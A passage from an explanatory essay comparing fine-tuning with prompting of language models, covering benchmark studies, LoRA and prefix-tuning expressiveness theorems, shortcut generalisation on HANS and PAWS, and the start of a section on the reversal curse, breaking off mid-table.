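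The complete recipe, called T-Few, was more accurate than few-shot prompting of models up to 16 times larger, about the difference in size between T0 and GPT-3. On RAFT, a collection of practical classification tasks with few labels, it beat the previous best system by 6 percentage points and was the first to score higher than people. Like ALBERT's scores on SuperGLUE, these results show that fine-tuning can work with very little data. They are weaker evidence that training itself beats prompting, because T0 had instruction tuning that GPT-3 lacked.

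Fine-tuned models also needed less computation for each prediction. An example in a prompt takes about as much computation as the test item, so a prediction with k examples takes about k + 1 times as much as one with none. With 32 examples, each film review takes about 33 times as much computation, while a fine-tuned model processes its examples only during training. A developer can store the intermediate values for the examples and reuse them, but Liu and colleagues calculated that 32 examples of 512 tokens each would need more than 144 gigabytes of memory in a model of GPT-3's size.

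Prompts kept growing anyway, because models could accept longer inputs. *Structured Prompting* (2022) raised the number of examples to 1,000. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) went past 2,000 with versions of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2, one of which accepted 80,000 tokens. Most of the paper's tasks had many possible labels. In Banking-77, for instance, the model sorts messages from bank customers into 77 categories, such as a failed top-up or a stolen card. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the 80,000-token model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets.

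This partly answers nostalgebraist's question about the fiftieth example. A model that can already add learns almost nothing from a fiftieth sum, but 50 bank messages can't cover all 77 categories, and later messages show where one category ends and the next begins. The model may still be looking answers up more than learning a rule. Bertsch and colleagues restricted the network so that each example could interact only with nearby ones, while the test item could draw on all of them, and accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that long prompts help mainly because the model can find relevant examples in them.

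Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same datasets. Prompting generally beat LoRA when examples were scarce, but on most datasets the highest score came from full fine-tuning with far more examples than a prompt could hold. Long prompts also cost more to run. An example in Banking-77 is about 27 tokens long, so 1,000 of them add about 27,000 tokens to a message shorter than one example. The researchers suggested that where running costs matter, fine-tuning on 4,096 examples might be the better choice even if prompting with 1,000 were just as accurate. Stronger models also gained less from very long prompts. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples of a task with 151 labels, accuracy levelled off early, and part of the gain came from the models no longer inventing labels.

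### Small fine-tuned models against current large ones

The broadest recent comparison is *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026). The researchers replaced the model in each of 24 papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2024 and 2026, usually a fine-tuned one, with a prompted model called Jev. Jev takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. They wrote the questions from each paper's own label definitions, gave Jev no examples, and kept the paper's test data and scoring, which gave them 46 test sets.

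Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the test sets, counting a deficit of up to half a point as a match. On the median test set, it reached 86 per cent of the original score. But in eight of those 12 cases, the original method had never trained on the task's labels. Among the 38 test sets where the original method had trained on them, Jev matched or beat it on only 4.

Jev did best on single judgements with self-explanatory labels. It beat the original methods at checking facts, recognising refusals and sorting scientific papers into 53 topics, where it scored 79.0 per cent against 70.2. It lost on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. On one of these, where the task was to name the relation between two things from a list of 352, it scored 54.1 against the fine-tuned model's 89.1. But it also lost by 18 points on LifeTox, where the task is to judge whether a piece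 of advice is safe and there are only two labels. Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers by hand and included 15 that they expected to be difficult, so prompting probably succeeded less often than it would have on a random sample.

They then took 13 cases where Jev had fallen short and tried several ways of using 500 labelled examples, plus a few hundred more for choosing between versions. They measured how much of the gap between the plain prompt and the paper's own method each way closed.

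| Method, with 500 training labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% |
| Fine-tuning an encoder (a BERT-like model, far smaller than current chatbots) | 59% |
| Automated search for better questions to ask Jev | 72% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% |

The third method combines prompting with a small trained classifier. A language model proposes new questions, Jev answers them, and the classifier learns from the labels how to turn the answers into a prediction. Jev's own weights stay the same, yet this method did about as well as fine-tuning an encoder. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA did better than either. Qwen is a different model from Jev, but its extra accuracy most likely came from the training. Without fine-tuning, Qwen did slightly worse on the questions optimised for Jev than Clef, another model built for this kind of question,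 and Clef did about as well as Jev.

Labels can convey annotators' conventions that a prompt leaves out. Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to conventions that the annotators had followed but the labels' names didn't reveal. In one dataset of hateful posts, for example, the annotators also gave the label "Incitement to Violence" to posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and used it 85 times, compared with the annotators' 150. When the researchers wrote conventions into the prompt, using 65 sentences, they gained 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 from the full search. Either the conventions matter less than they thought, or many of them are easier to show with examples than to put into a sentence.

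Evidence from other languages fits the idea that fine-tuning helps more when labels follow specific conventions. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most large models with a zero-shot prompt equalled or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model at judging sentiment, which people largely agree on without instructions. The fine-tuned models beat most of the large models at identifying genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines.

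The other recent studies each cover one or two tasks. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested models on 2,000 conflict events, and *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) used two datasets, CLV and WIPO. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) extracted 26 kinds of information from contracts, and *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) extracted medical terms from Japanese clinical text. Huynh and Pham's *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (2026) classified Reddit posts by the mental-health forum they came from.

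| Task | Best small fine-tuned model | Score | Best prompted model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict events (accuracy) | ConfliBERT, 110 million weights | 79.7% | Gemini Flash, no examples | 65.9% |
| CLV (F1) | Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA | 0.860 | Claude Opus 4.6, five examples | 0.823 |
| WIPO (F1) | Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA | 0.785 | Claude Opus 4.6, five examples | 0.752 |
| Contracts (F1) | Olava Extract | 0.842 | Best frontier model | 0.820 |
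| Japanese clinical terms (F1) | NICT-BERT | 0.841 | MedGemma-27B, no examples | 0.337 |
| Posts about anxiety (F1) | MentalBERT | 0.831 | Claude Sonnet 5, no examples | 0.846 |

The small models win five of these six rows, but several of the wins are less decisive than they look. The conflict study used only zero-shot prompts and expected the commercial models to improve with examples. The Japanese study prompted only models whose weights are public, not the strongest commercial ones. It also found that fine-tuning helps large models, since every fine-tuned model with at least 13 billion weights beat the BERT baselines. On contracts, the specialist model was ahead by only 0.022 overall. It led outright on 5 of the 26 kinds of information, tied on 4 and trailed another model on 17. The results for CLV and WIPO are more convincing, because the prompted models could use examples and still trailed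 by more than three points.

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to extract the names of people, places and organisations from English text. After training on about 14,000 sentences, the best model scored 93.85 F1. Prompted GPT-3 scored 90.91, but a comparison with such an old model is badly out of date. Their biomedical results are more useful because they show that a larger model is not always better, even after fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned language model there scored 4 points below an older specialist system based on BERT.

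*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that small fine-tuned encoders matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on familiar benchmarks for classifying film reviews, news topics and encyclopaedia categories. The encoders were also faster and cheaper to run.

Huynh and Pham's study is the exception in the table, but its details make the result harder to interpret. MentalBERT had trained on 29,558 posts. A 3-billion-weight Qwen model, fine-tuned on 9,997 posts, scored 0.812, between the prompted commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846), so whether fine-tuning beats prompting here depends on which company's model is prompted. Luna's score was reduced because 15 per cent of its outputs matched none of the permitted labels and counted as wrong.

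The ranking also depends on whether the posts name the condition. About 69 per cent of the posts from the anxiety forum contain "anxiety" or a close variant. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of all the conditions from the test posts, the fine-tuned Qwen model's score fell from 0.812 to 0.559 and MentalBERT's fell to 0.702. The score of Luna, the prompted model, fell only to 0.720, which put it ahead of both. (They did not run Claude Sonnet 5 on this version.) The fine-tuned models may have learned to rely on the keyword because it worked so well in training. The study can't establish that, since the models also differ in size and design, but some of a fine-tuned model's lead on an ordinary test set may come from features of that dataset.

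### OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service

In May 2026, OpenAI began to close the service that lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

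*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to developers explaining the decision. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting was "now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses required fine-tuning. Only a year earlier, it had recommended fine-tuning to businesses and compared it to having a suit tailored.

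The email is good evidence that many customers no longer find fine-tuning worth the trouble, but weak evidence about what fine-tuning can achieve. Its reasons are mostly cost, speed and demand, which can favour prompting even where fine-tuning is more accurate. In Šuppa and Kopčan's experiments, the search for better questions typically cost $1.66 and took 11 minutes, while LoRA needed about an hour on a high-end processor and someone able to write the training code. LoRA was 3.7 points more accurate on average, but many companies would reasonably choose the search.

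Demand may also have fallen because OpenAI offered fine-tuning only for older models. In a forum thread called *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer pointed out that customers could fine-tune only versions of GPT-4.1 on examples, and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. Both are much older than GPT-5.5, so customers had to choose between fine-tuning an old model and prompting a new one. Nobody outside OpenAI could find out how well a fine-tuned GPT-5.5 would do. Another developer in the thread guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power, but the company's announcement doesn't confirm this.

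Other companies have not followed. Sawers, who writes for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, notes that customers can still fine-tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon, and that anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights. Mastercard does this to identify merchants from the abbreviated text in card transactions. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), by researchers at Mastercard and elsewhere, reports that its deployed model, a Llama 3.1-8B with LoRA, reaches 96.95 F1. Across 16 combinations of small model and prompt, fine-tuning added between 20.8 and 92.1 points. In the most extreme case, then, the prompted model scored below 8, and a small company that needs a cheap model for a task like this could not rely on prompting alone.

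## Can fine-tuning reduce what a network is able to compute?

Full fine-tuning cannot reduce a network's capacity. The design of a network fixes its layers and how they connect, and the weights then determine which function it computes. For a network with P weights, training can choose from the set

F = { f_θ : θ is any list of P numbers }

The base model is one member of the set F, and full fine-tuning replaces it with another. Fine-tuning doesn't change the network's design, so F stays the same.

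Prompting searches a different set. The weights stay at their current values θ, and the user varies the text p that comes before the input x:

F_prompt(θ) = { x ↦ f_θ(p, x) : p is any prompt that fits }

This set depends on the weights, so fine-tuning can shrink or enlarge it. As an extreme example, a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every prompt, even if the same architecture with other weights would be GPT-2.

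Many forms of fine-tuning also change the design or hold some of the weights fixed. These choices can restrict capacity.

### A new output layer

GPT-2 assigns a probability to each of 50,257 tokens, so in ten steps it can write any of about 10⁴⁷ sequences. Replacing its output layer with a two-way classification head limits it to returning one of two labels, whatever the values of the remaining weights.

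This restriction applies before the first training step. The developer can remove it by restoring the original output layer, though training may have changed the values that layer receives.

### How much LoRA restricts the weights

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method of freezing each weight matrix W and training a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. B then has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The developer chooses r, the rank. With r = 8, the numbers are:

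- Values in W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- Trained values in B and A: 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.39 per cent as many

For an input x, the network adds BAx to its old result Wx. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096, so BAx can vary in at most 8 independent directions. Nothing is added for inputs where Ax = 0, and these inputs form a space of at least 4,088 dimensions. Full fine-tuning can turn W into any matrix of the same size, while LoRA can only add a matrix of rank 8 or less to W.

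LoRA doesn't remove anything the original network could compute, because setting B to zero gives back W exactly. It limits what training can add. (Whether LoRA also reduces forgetting in practice is a question for experiments.)

LoRA's rank limits the change to each layer, but changes to several layers can combine to do more. For example, if a layer passes on two numbers unchanged, flipping the sign of both requires a change of rank 2, so LoRA with rank 1 can flip only one of them. If the network has two such layers in a row, LoRA can flip a different number in each layer, and rank 1 is enough.

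Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, turned this idea into a general result. They asked what rank LoRA needs to make a frozen network match a target network exactly. For L layers with no nonlinear steps between them, let E be the difference between the target matrix and the product of the frozen ones. Under mild conditions, the smallest error that LoRA of rank R can achieve is

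σ_(RL+1)(E)

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of E, which measure the sizes of its independent parts from largest to smallest. LoRA can remove the RL largest parts, and the error is the size of the largest part left. If E has rank RL or less, nothing is left and the match is exact.

Zeng and Lee then extended the result to ordinary fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. An exact match is possible if

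R ≥ width × (depth of target ÷ depth of frozen network)

For example, a frozen network with 32 layers of 1,024 units can match any 4-layer target of the same width using rank-128 updates, even if its own weights are random. By contrast, training only the later layers can fail, because if the first layer has random weights and stays frozen, no setting of the other layers will match even a one-layer target.

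For a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all current language models, Zeng and Lee proved that a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the vector that represents each token) is enough to match any target of the same size. With an embedding size of 4,096, the rank would be 2,048. B and A would then have 16,777,216 values between them, exactly as many as W, so using them would not reduce the number of values to train for these matrices. The proof leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and are standard in real transformers. It also assumes that training can change the biases (constants added in each layer) in addition to B and A.

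These ranks are sufficient for any target, and a target close to the frozen network needs a lower rank. The theory therefore does not guarantee that rank 8 can turn a model into an arbitrary model of the same size. When rank 8 works well in practice, it is probably because the task needed only a small change.

### What a prompt cannot change

A short prompt can select only a limited number of functions. With a vocabulary of three words, a one-word prompt can select at most 3 functions, but there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign an output word to each input word. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that replacing the word with a trained vector removes this limit, at least for a specially built transformer. Using a vector also gives more control over a real model. Prompting LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens produced 24,426 different completions,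 while varying a single vector produced at least 46,812.

A prompt made of such vectors is a soft prompt. Prefix-tuning, which *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced, adds trained vectors at every layer. Any text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a limit on prefixes also applies to text prompts.

Petrov and colleagues found such a limit in the attention layer, where each token's vector takes in information from the others. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the vectors of the content, such as the words of a film review. One attention head calculates a score for each pair of positions, e_ij = exp(xᵢᵀHxⱼ), leaving out a scaling constant. The matrix H comes from the model's weights. The head then divides position i's attention among the content positions and uses the shares to form an output:

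A_ij = e_ij / Σₖ e_ik

tᵢ = Σⱼ A_ij W_V xⱼ

W_V is another weight matrix. Now add one prefix vector s. Its score, e_is, joins the sum in the denominator, and the prefix receives the share αᵢ = e_is / (e_is + Σₖ e_ik). The content positions divide the rest in the same proportions as before:

A′_ij = (1 − αᵢ) A_ij

t′ᵢ = αᵢ W_V s + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ

The prefix thus adds a fixed vector, W_V s, to the output. The content determines how much of this vector is added but cannot change its direction. Suppose a head at the end of a review gives 0.6 of its attention to "impossible" and 0.2 to "slow". If a prefix takes half of the attention, these fall to 0.3 and 0.1, and "impossible" still gets three times as much as "slow". A longer prefix can add several fixed vectors, but the ratio stays the same. Fine-tuning can change H so that "slow" gets more attention than "impossible".

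The result is exact only for a single layer. The mixed-in vector changes the input to the next layer, so a prefix can alter how attention is divided there. Petrov and colleagues argued that this effect is also limited, because each new term in the next layer's scores depends on at most one of the two positions. They left out the processing steps between attention layers, so the argument is weaker evidence about real models.

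They tested the idea on tiny transformers. One had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91 per cent accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, but tuning a one-vector prefix instead gave 0 per cent. Another transformer had learned four tasks, which were sorting in ascending or descending order and adding one or two to each digit. It had no way to tell which task a user wanted, but a prefix could make it do any one of them with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

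In a deeper network trained on the same four tasks, a prefix also got the network to sort the digits and then add one, a combination that was not in the training data, with 93 per cent accuracy. A prefix failed to get it to replace each digit with the number of times that digit occurs, scoring 1 per cent. In a separate test of that counting task, LoRA of rank 1 reached 92 per cent, while a prefix with the same number of trained values scored 0, so the number of trained values can't explain the failure.

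These networks had learned at most four tasks. A large language model has learned far more ways of dividing attention, so there are far more for a prompt to select and combine. The experiments support the claim that prompts work by drawing on what the model learned in pretraining, but they don't show how often a real task requires something the model didn't learn.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They treated a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities for the tasks in its pretraining data and updates them as it processes the input. A prompt is then evidence about which task the input comes from. They derived which target tasks an ideal prompt can adapt the network to, and found limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

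Petrov and colleagues described prefix-tuning as strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that this ordering fails for a single attention head. If the input is one token and there is no prefix, the token receives all the attention, and the output is W_V x plus a constant, which is a straight-line function of x whatever the weights. With a prefix, attention is split between the token and the prefix in proportions that depend on x through an exponential, so the output is generally a nonlinear function of x. Changing the head's weights cannot produce that function without a prefix, although other layers in a full network might.

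### Proofs that prompts can compute almost anything

Four months after describing these limits, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved a result that seems to contradict them. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* shows that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired.

The prefix works like a table of answers. Each of its N vectors stores a point pₖ on the sphere and the target function's value there, f(pₖ). For an input x, the head computes

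Σₖ exp(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩) f(pₖ) / Σₖ exp(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩)

The product ⟨x, pₖ⟩ is largest for stored points close to x, so the output is an average of the stored values, weighted toward the points nearest x. A larger λ strengthens this weighting, and a longer prefix lets the stored points be closer together. Transformers with T + 2 attention layers can do the same for functions of T inputs.

The earlier limit still holds, since a table of answers for a single input needs no new pattern of attention among the content tokens. The researchers call the network pretrained, but its weights are "constructed rather than trained" for this purpose. They consider the construction for sequences very unlikely to arise from real data.

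The prefix could also need to be extremely long. On a sphere of dimension 8, halving the error multiplies Petrov and colleagues' upper bound on the prefix length by 2³⁷⁸, which is more than 10¹¹³, though they note that a better proof might lower the bound. When training sets the weights instead, halving the error typically multiplies the number of trained values by 2⁸ = 256.

*Ask, and it shall be given* proves a similar result for computer programs, again for a special transformer. This single finite transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt, much as a computer can run any program.

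Two papers show that the weights don't need to be specially chosen. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer with random weights can almost certainly approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right soft prompt. They construct the prompt by solving linear equations for vectors that make the attention scores match a standard smoothing formula, which averages known values near the input. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, showed that random transformers can almost always simulate any transformer in a given class with suitable input vectors.

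These proofs make universality a poor measure of what a trained model can do. A random network cannot translate text or label a review from a written instruction, yet with a suitable soft prompt it can approximate almost any function. The prompt then contains the information about the task, so whoever constructs it must already have that information.

Real prompts are also limited in size. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, proved that for any transformer, the number of input-output pairs that a prompt can make it memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. That number also has a ceiling, however long the prompt is. This is compatible with Hsu and Lai's theorem, because the ceiling applies when the numbers in the prompt vectors have a maximum size, while Hsu and Lai's vectors grow as the approximation improves.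 Meyer and colleagues also calculated that the construction in an earlier universality proof needs a prompt of more than 10^(10⁶⁴⁰) values to memorise two pairs of two-token sequences.

Ordinary users can enter only text, not arbitrary vectors. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers, even if the prompt's length can grow polynomially with the length of the answers. There are fewer short prompts than long answers, so short prompts can't specify every long answer. As a prompt gets very long, the question makes up a smaller part of the input and has less influence, until questions of the same length that end in the same token get the same answer.

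These results concern extreme lengths and don't establish the length at which a given model would start to fail. In the experiments, Llama 2 was much more accurate with a thousand examples in the prompt than with ten. Yu and colleagues' proof doesn't conflict with the universality results either, because those use soft prompts or specially built transformers.

### Which weights training finds

Most of these theorems are about whether suitable weights or prompts exist, and finding them is a separate problem. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. For LoRA, *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) describes an earlier proof that training ends either at a low-rank solution with the lowest possible loss or at a very different solution of high rank.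 Zeng and Lee found that on small nonlinear networks, ordinary LoRA training gave better solutions at low ranks than the construction in their proof, which didn't have to be optimal.

Full fine-tuning can in principle reach any weights, but a short run can reach only those near its starting point. If plain gradient descent takes T steps with learning rate η, and no gradient is longer than G, the weights move at most ηTG. With 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.00001 and gradients of length 1 or less, they move at most 0.01. A short run may therefore fail to teach a task that the network has the capacity to perform. The original weights are the same short distance away afterwards, but further training will move back towards them only if the old abilities lower the loss on the new data.

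In the sorting experiment, full fine-tuning on descending order reduced the network's accuracy on ascending order from 91 per cent to 0. Its behaviour changed but its capacity did not, because it still had the same layer and number of weights. The loss was unavoidable here because the input was only a list of digits, with nothing to indicate which order the user wanted.

A language model doesn't face that conflict when one prompt asks for a label and another asks for a translation, because the same network can do both, as many base models already do to some extent. If the model answers "Positive" to a request for French after full fine-tuning on reviews, the cause must be the weights that training selected, because other weights would have labelled the reviews just as well and kept the ability to translate into French.

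## Given the same examples, does fine-tuning or prompting generalise better?

Many settings of the weights give the right answer on every training example but different answers on unfamiliar inputs, so the setting that fine-tuning finds matters even within a single task. Prompting has a similar problem, because more than one rule usually fits a handful of solved examples. Brown and colleagues expected fine-tuned models to pick up the wrong rule more often. Testing this requires giving both methods the same model and the same examples, which the early comparisons didn't do.

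### How word overlap misleads a model

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). These two pairs come from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment |
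| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No entailment |

In both pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. A model that identifies who paid whom labels both pairs correctly. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words labels only the first correctly. If the training data had only pairs like the first, both models would have a perfect training score.

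MNLI, a standard training set for this task, comes close to that. Among its pairs with complete word overlap, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut gives the right answer for 89 per cent of them. Even the 261 are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can keep the shortcut and add an exception for negation.

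To find out whether models use the shortcut, the researchers built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It also covers two narrower shortcuts. The first is to assume that a sentence entails any run of consecutive words within it, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The second is to assume that it entails any complete clause within it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". A model that always follows these shortcuts scores exactly 50 per cent overall.

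BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, did well on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the answer was entailment and far below chance when it wasn't. It got every pair wrong in which the subject and object swap places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But other researchers had found that the same pretrained BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training data more than the network, and adding HANS-like examples to the data reduced the problem. Three older kinds of network trained on MNLI also failed, so the failure isn't unique to fine-tuned language models.

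### A huge prompted model against small fine-tuned ones

In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) compared a prompted GPT-3 with BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the full datasets and gave GPT-3 16 examples from the same data in its prompt. Besides HANS, they used PAWS, a companion to a dataset called QQP. In both PAWS and QQP, the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same, but PAWS pairs have nearly the same words even when their meanings differ. A typical pair would be "How do I change dollars into euros?" and "How do I change euros into dollars?"

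| Accuracy (%) | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| HANS | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |

Si and colleagues concluded that prompting was more robust, because GPT-3's accuracy fell much less between the ordinary test and the difficult one. The HANS result is weak support for this. GPT-3 lost only 2.3 points, but it started more than 11 points behind RoBERTa and still finished slightly behind. The PAWS result is much stronger evidence, because both fine-tuned models did worse on that test than random guessing would.

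GPT-3 also did better on reading-comprehension questions from unfamiliar sources, with an F1 of 77.2 compared with 62.1 for a small RoBERTa. It had eight solved examples and scored the same whether they came from the old sources or the new ones. GPT-3 therefore seems to have used the examples more to identify the task than to learn what the texts would be like.

None of this isolates the effect of prompting. As Mosbach and colleagues pointed out, GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa. The two models also had different numbers of examples. The "GPT-3" in most of these tests was code-davinci-002, a later model also known as Codex or GPT-3.5, which did better than other versions in preliminary tests. The result could help someone choosing between these models in 2022, but a fine-tuned GPT-3 might have done as well or better on PAWS.

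### The same models and the same 16 examples

Mosbach and colleagues controlled for model size by testing both methods on the same seven OPT models, a family released by Meta. The models had 125 million to 30 billion parameters and shared the same pretraining data. Each model received 16 examples, either in its prompt or as training data for 40 passes of fine-tuning. They repeated this with ten different samples of 16, because the choice of examples affects both methods. The examples came from MNLI or RTE, another inference dataset, and the out-of-distribution test was the word-overlap part of HANS.

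The two methods did about equally well in-distribution. The next table gives each model's score on HANS when fine-tuned minus its score when prompted, averaged over the ten samples.

| OPT model | With 16 RTE examples | With 16 MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 points | +1 point |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

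Neither method did well on HANS with the smaller models. Fine-tuning was clearly ahead at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion did about as well as a prompted one with 30 billion. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't inevitably teach a shortcut. But the lead disappeared at 30 billion, where prompting began to work. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning wins at this size too, though in their main comparison they selected fine-tuned models by their scores on HANS itself.

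That selection matters because fine-tuning produces a series of models, or checkpoints, as training goes on. Developers usually pick the one with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training source. When the researchers did this, as in the table above, only the largest models generalised well to HANS. When they picked by accuracy on HANS, smaller models did well too. For instance, seven of the ten 2.7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on RTE examples did at least as well on HANS as on RTE. In some runs, accuracy on HANS changed sharply partway through training, after about 75 steps in one experiment. A single run can therefore produce some checkpoints that generalise well and others that generalise badly, and ordinary held-out accuracy is a poor way to tell them apart.

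A developer may need only a few out-of-distribution examples to choose a good checkpoint. Across the checkpoints of a run, accuracy on 50 random HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the whole test. However, the developer could also train on those 50 examples or put them in a prompt. If only the fine-tuned model benefits from them, the comparison with prompting is no longer equal.

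The PAWS half of the experiment settled very little because most of the models hadn't learned the original task, QQP. Only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat the majority baseline on QQP (the score for always giving the most common answer), and most prompted models didn't beat it either. Their PAWS results therefore can't show whether models learn the task through a shortcut. GPT-3's lead on PAWS, the strongest result in favour of prompting, still has no equivalent in a comparison of models of equal size.

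With 128 training examples, the larger fine-tuned models did better on HANS, while the smallest improved only in-distribution. LoRA gave much the same results as full fine-tuning. The researchers repeated the RTE experiment with another model family, Pythia. Fine-tuning matched prompting at 2.8 billion parameters and beat it by 2 to 8 points at the other four sizes, the largest of which was 12 billion.

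### Shortcuts in prompts

Prompted models can also learn the wrong thing from their examples. Si and colleagues demonstrated this in another part of their paper, using questions that test for social stereotypes. Some questions are ambiguous. If a story mentions a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop and doesn't say who needed help, the right answer is that nobody can tell. In others, the story gives the answer. The researchers changed only the eight solved examples in GPT-3's prompt:

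| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced mixture | 96.8% | 76.0% |
| Ambiguous questions, all answered "can't tell" | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| Ambiguous questions, all with stereotyped answers | 2.6% | 97.3% |

In the second row, GPT-3 mostly answered "can't tell" even when the story gave the answer. It had picked up a spurious correlation from eight examples, without any change to its weights. But prompting makes such a mistake easier to undo. Adding a short instruction about fairness to the stereotyped prompt raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 2.6 to 96.6 per cent, although accuracy on clear questions fell to 51.5 per cent.

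Newer models also vary in how they use a prompt. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and a rule spread across the prompt implied another. About a third of the models tended to copy the nearby example. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers to classify pictures of birds from labelled examples in the input, where water birds usually appear in front of water. Models trained in the standard way ignored the examples and were less accurate on birds with an unusual background.

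Fine-tuning on more examples with spurious patterns doesn't always make a model less accurate. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant patterns in the training data of Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, correct answers always contained a date. Raising the share of contaminated examples from 10 to 90 per cent often lowered accuracy, but in some arithmetic tests accuracy held steady or rose slightly. They didn't test prompting, so their results don't show which method generalises better.

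### Facts that a model learns in only one direction

Prompting has a much clearer advantage when the examples contain new facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. They then asked the model for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

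| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% |
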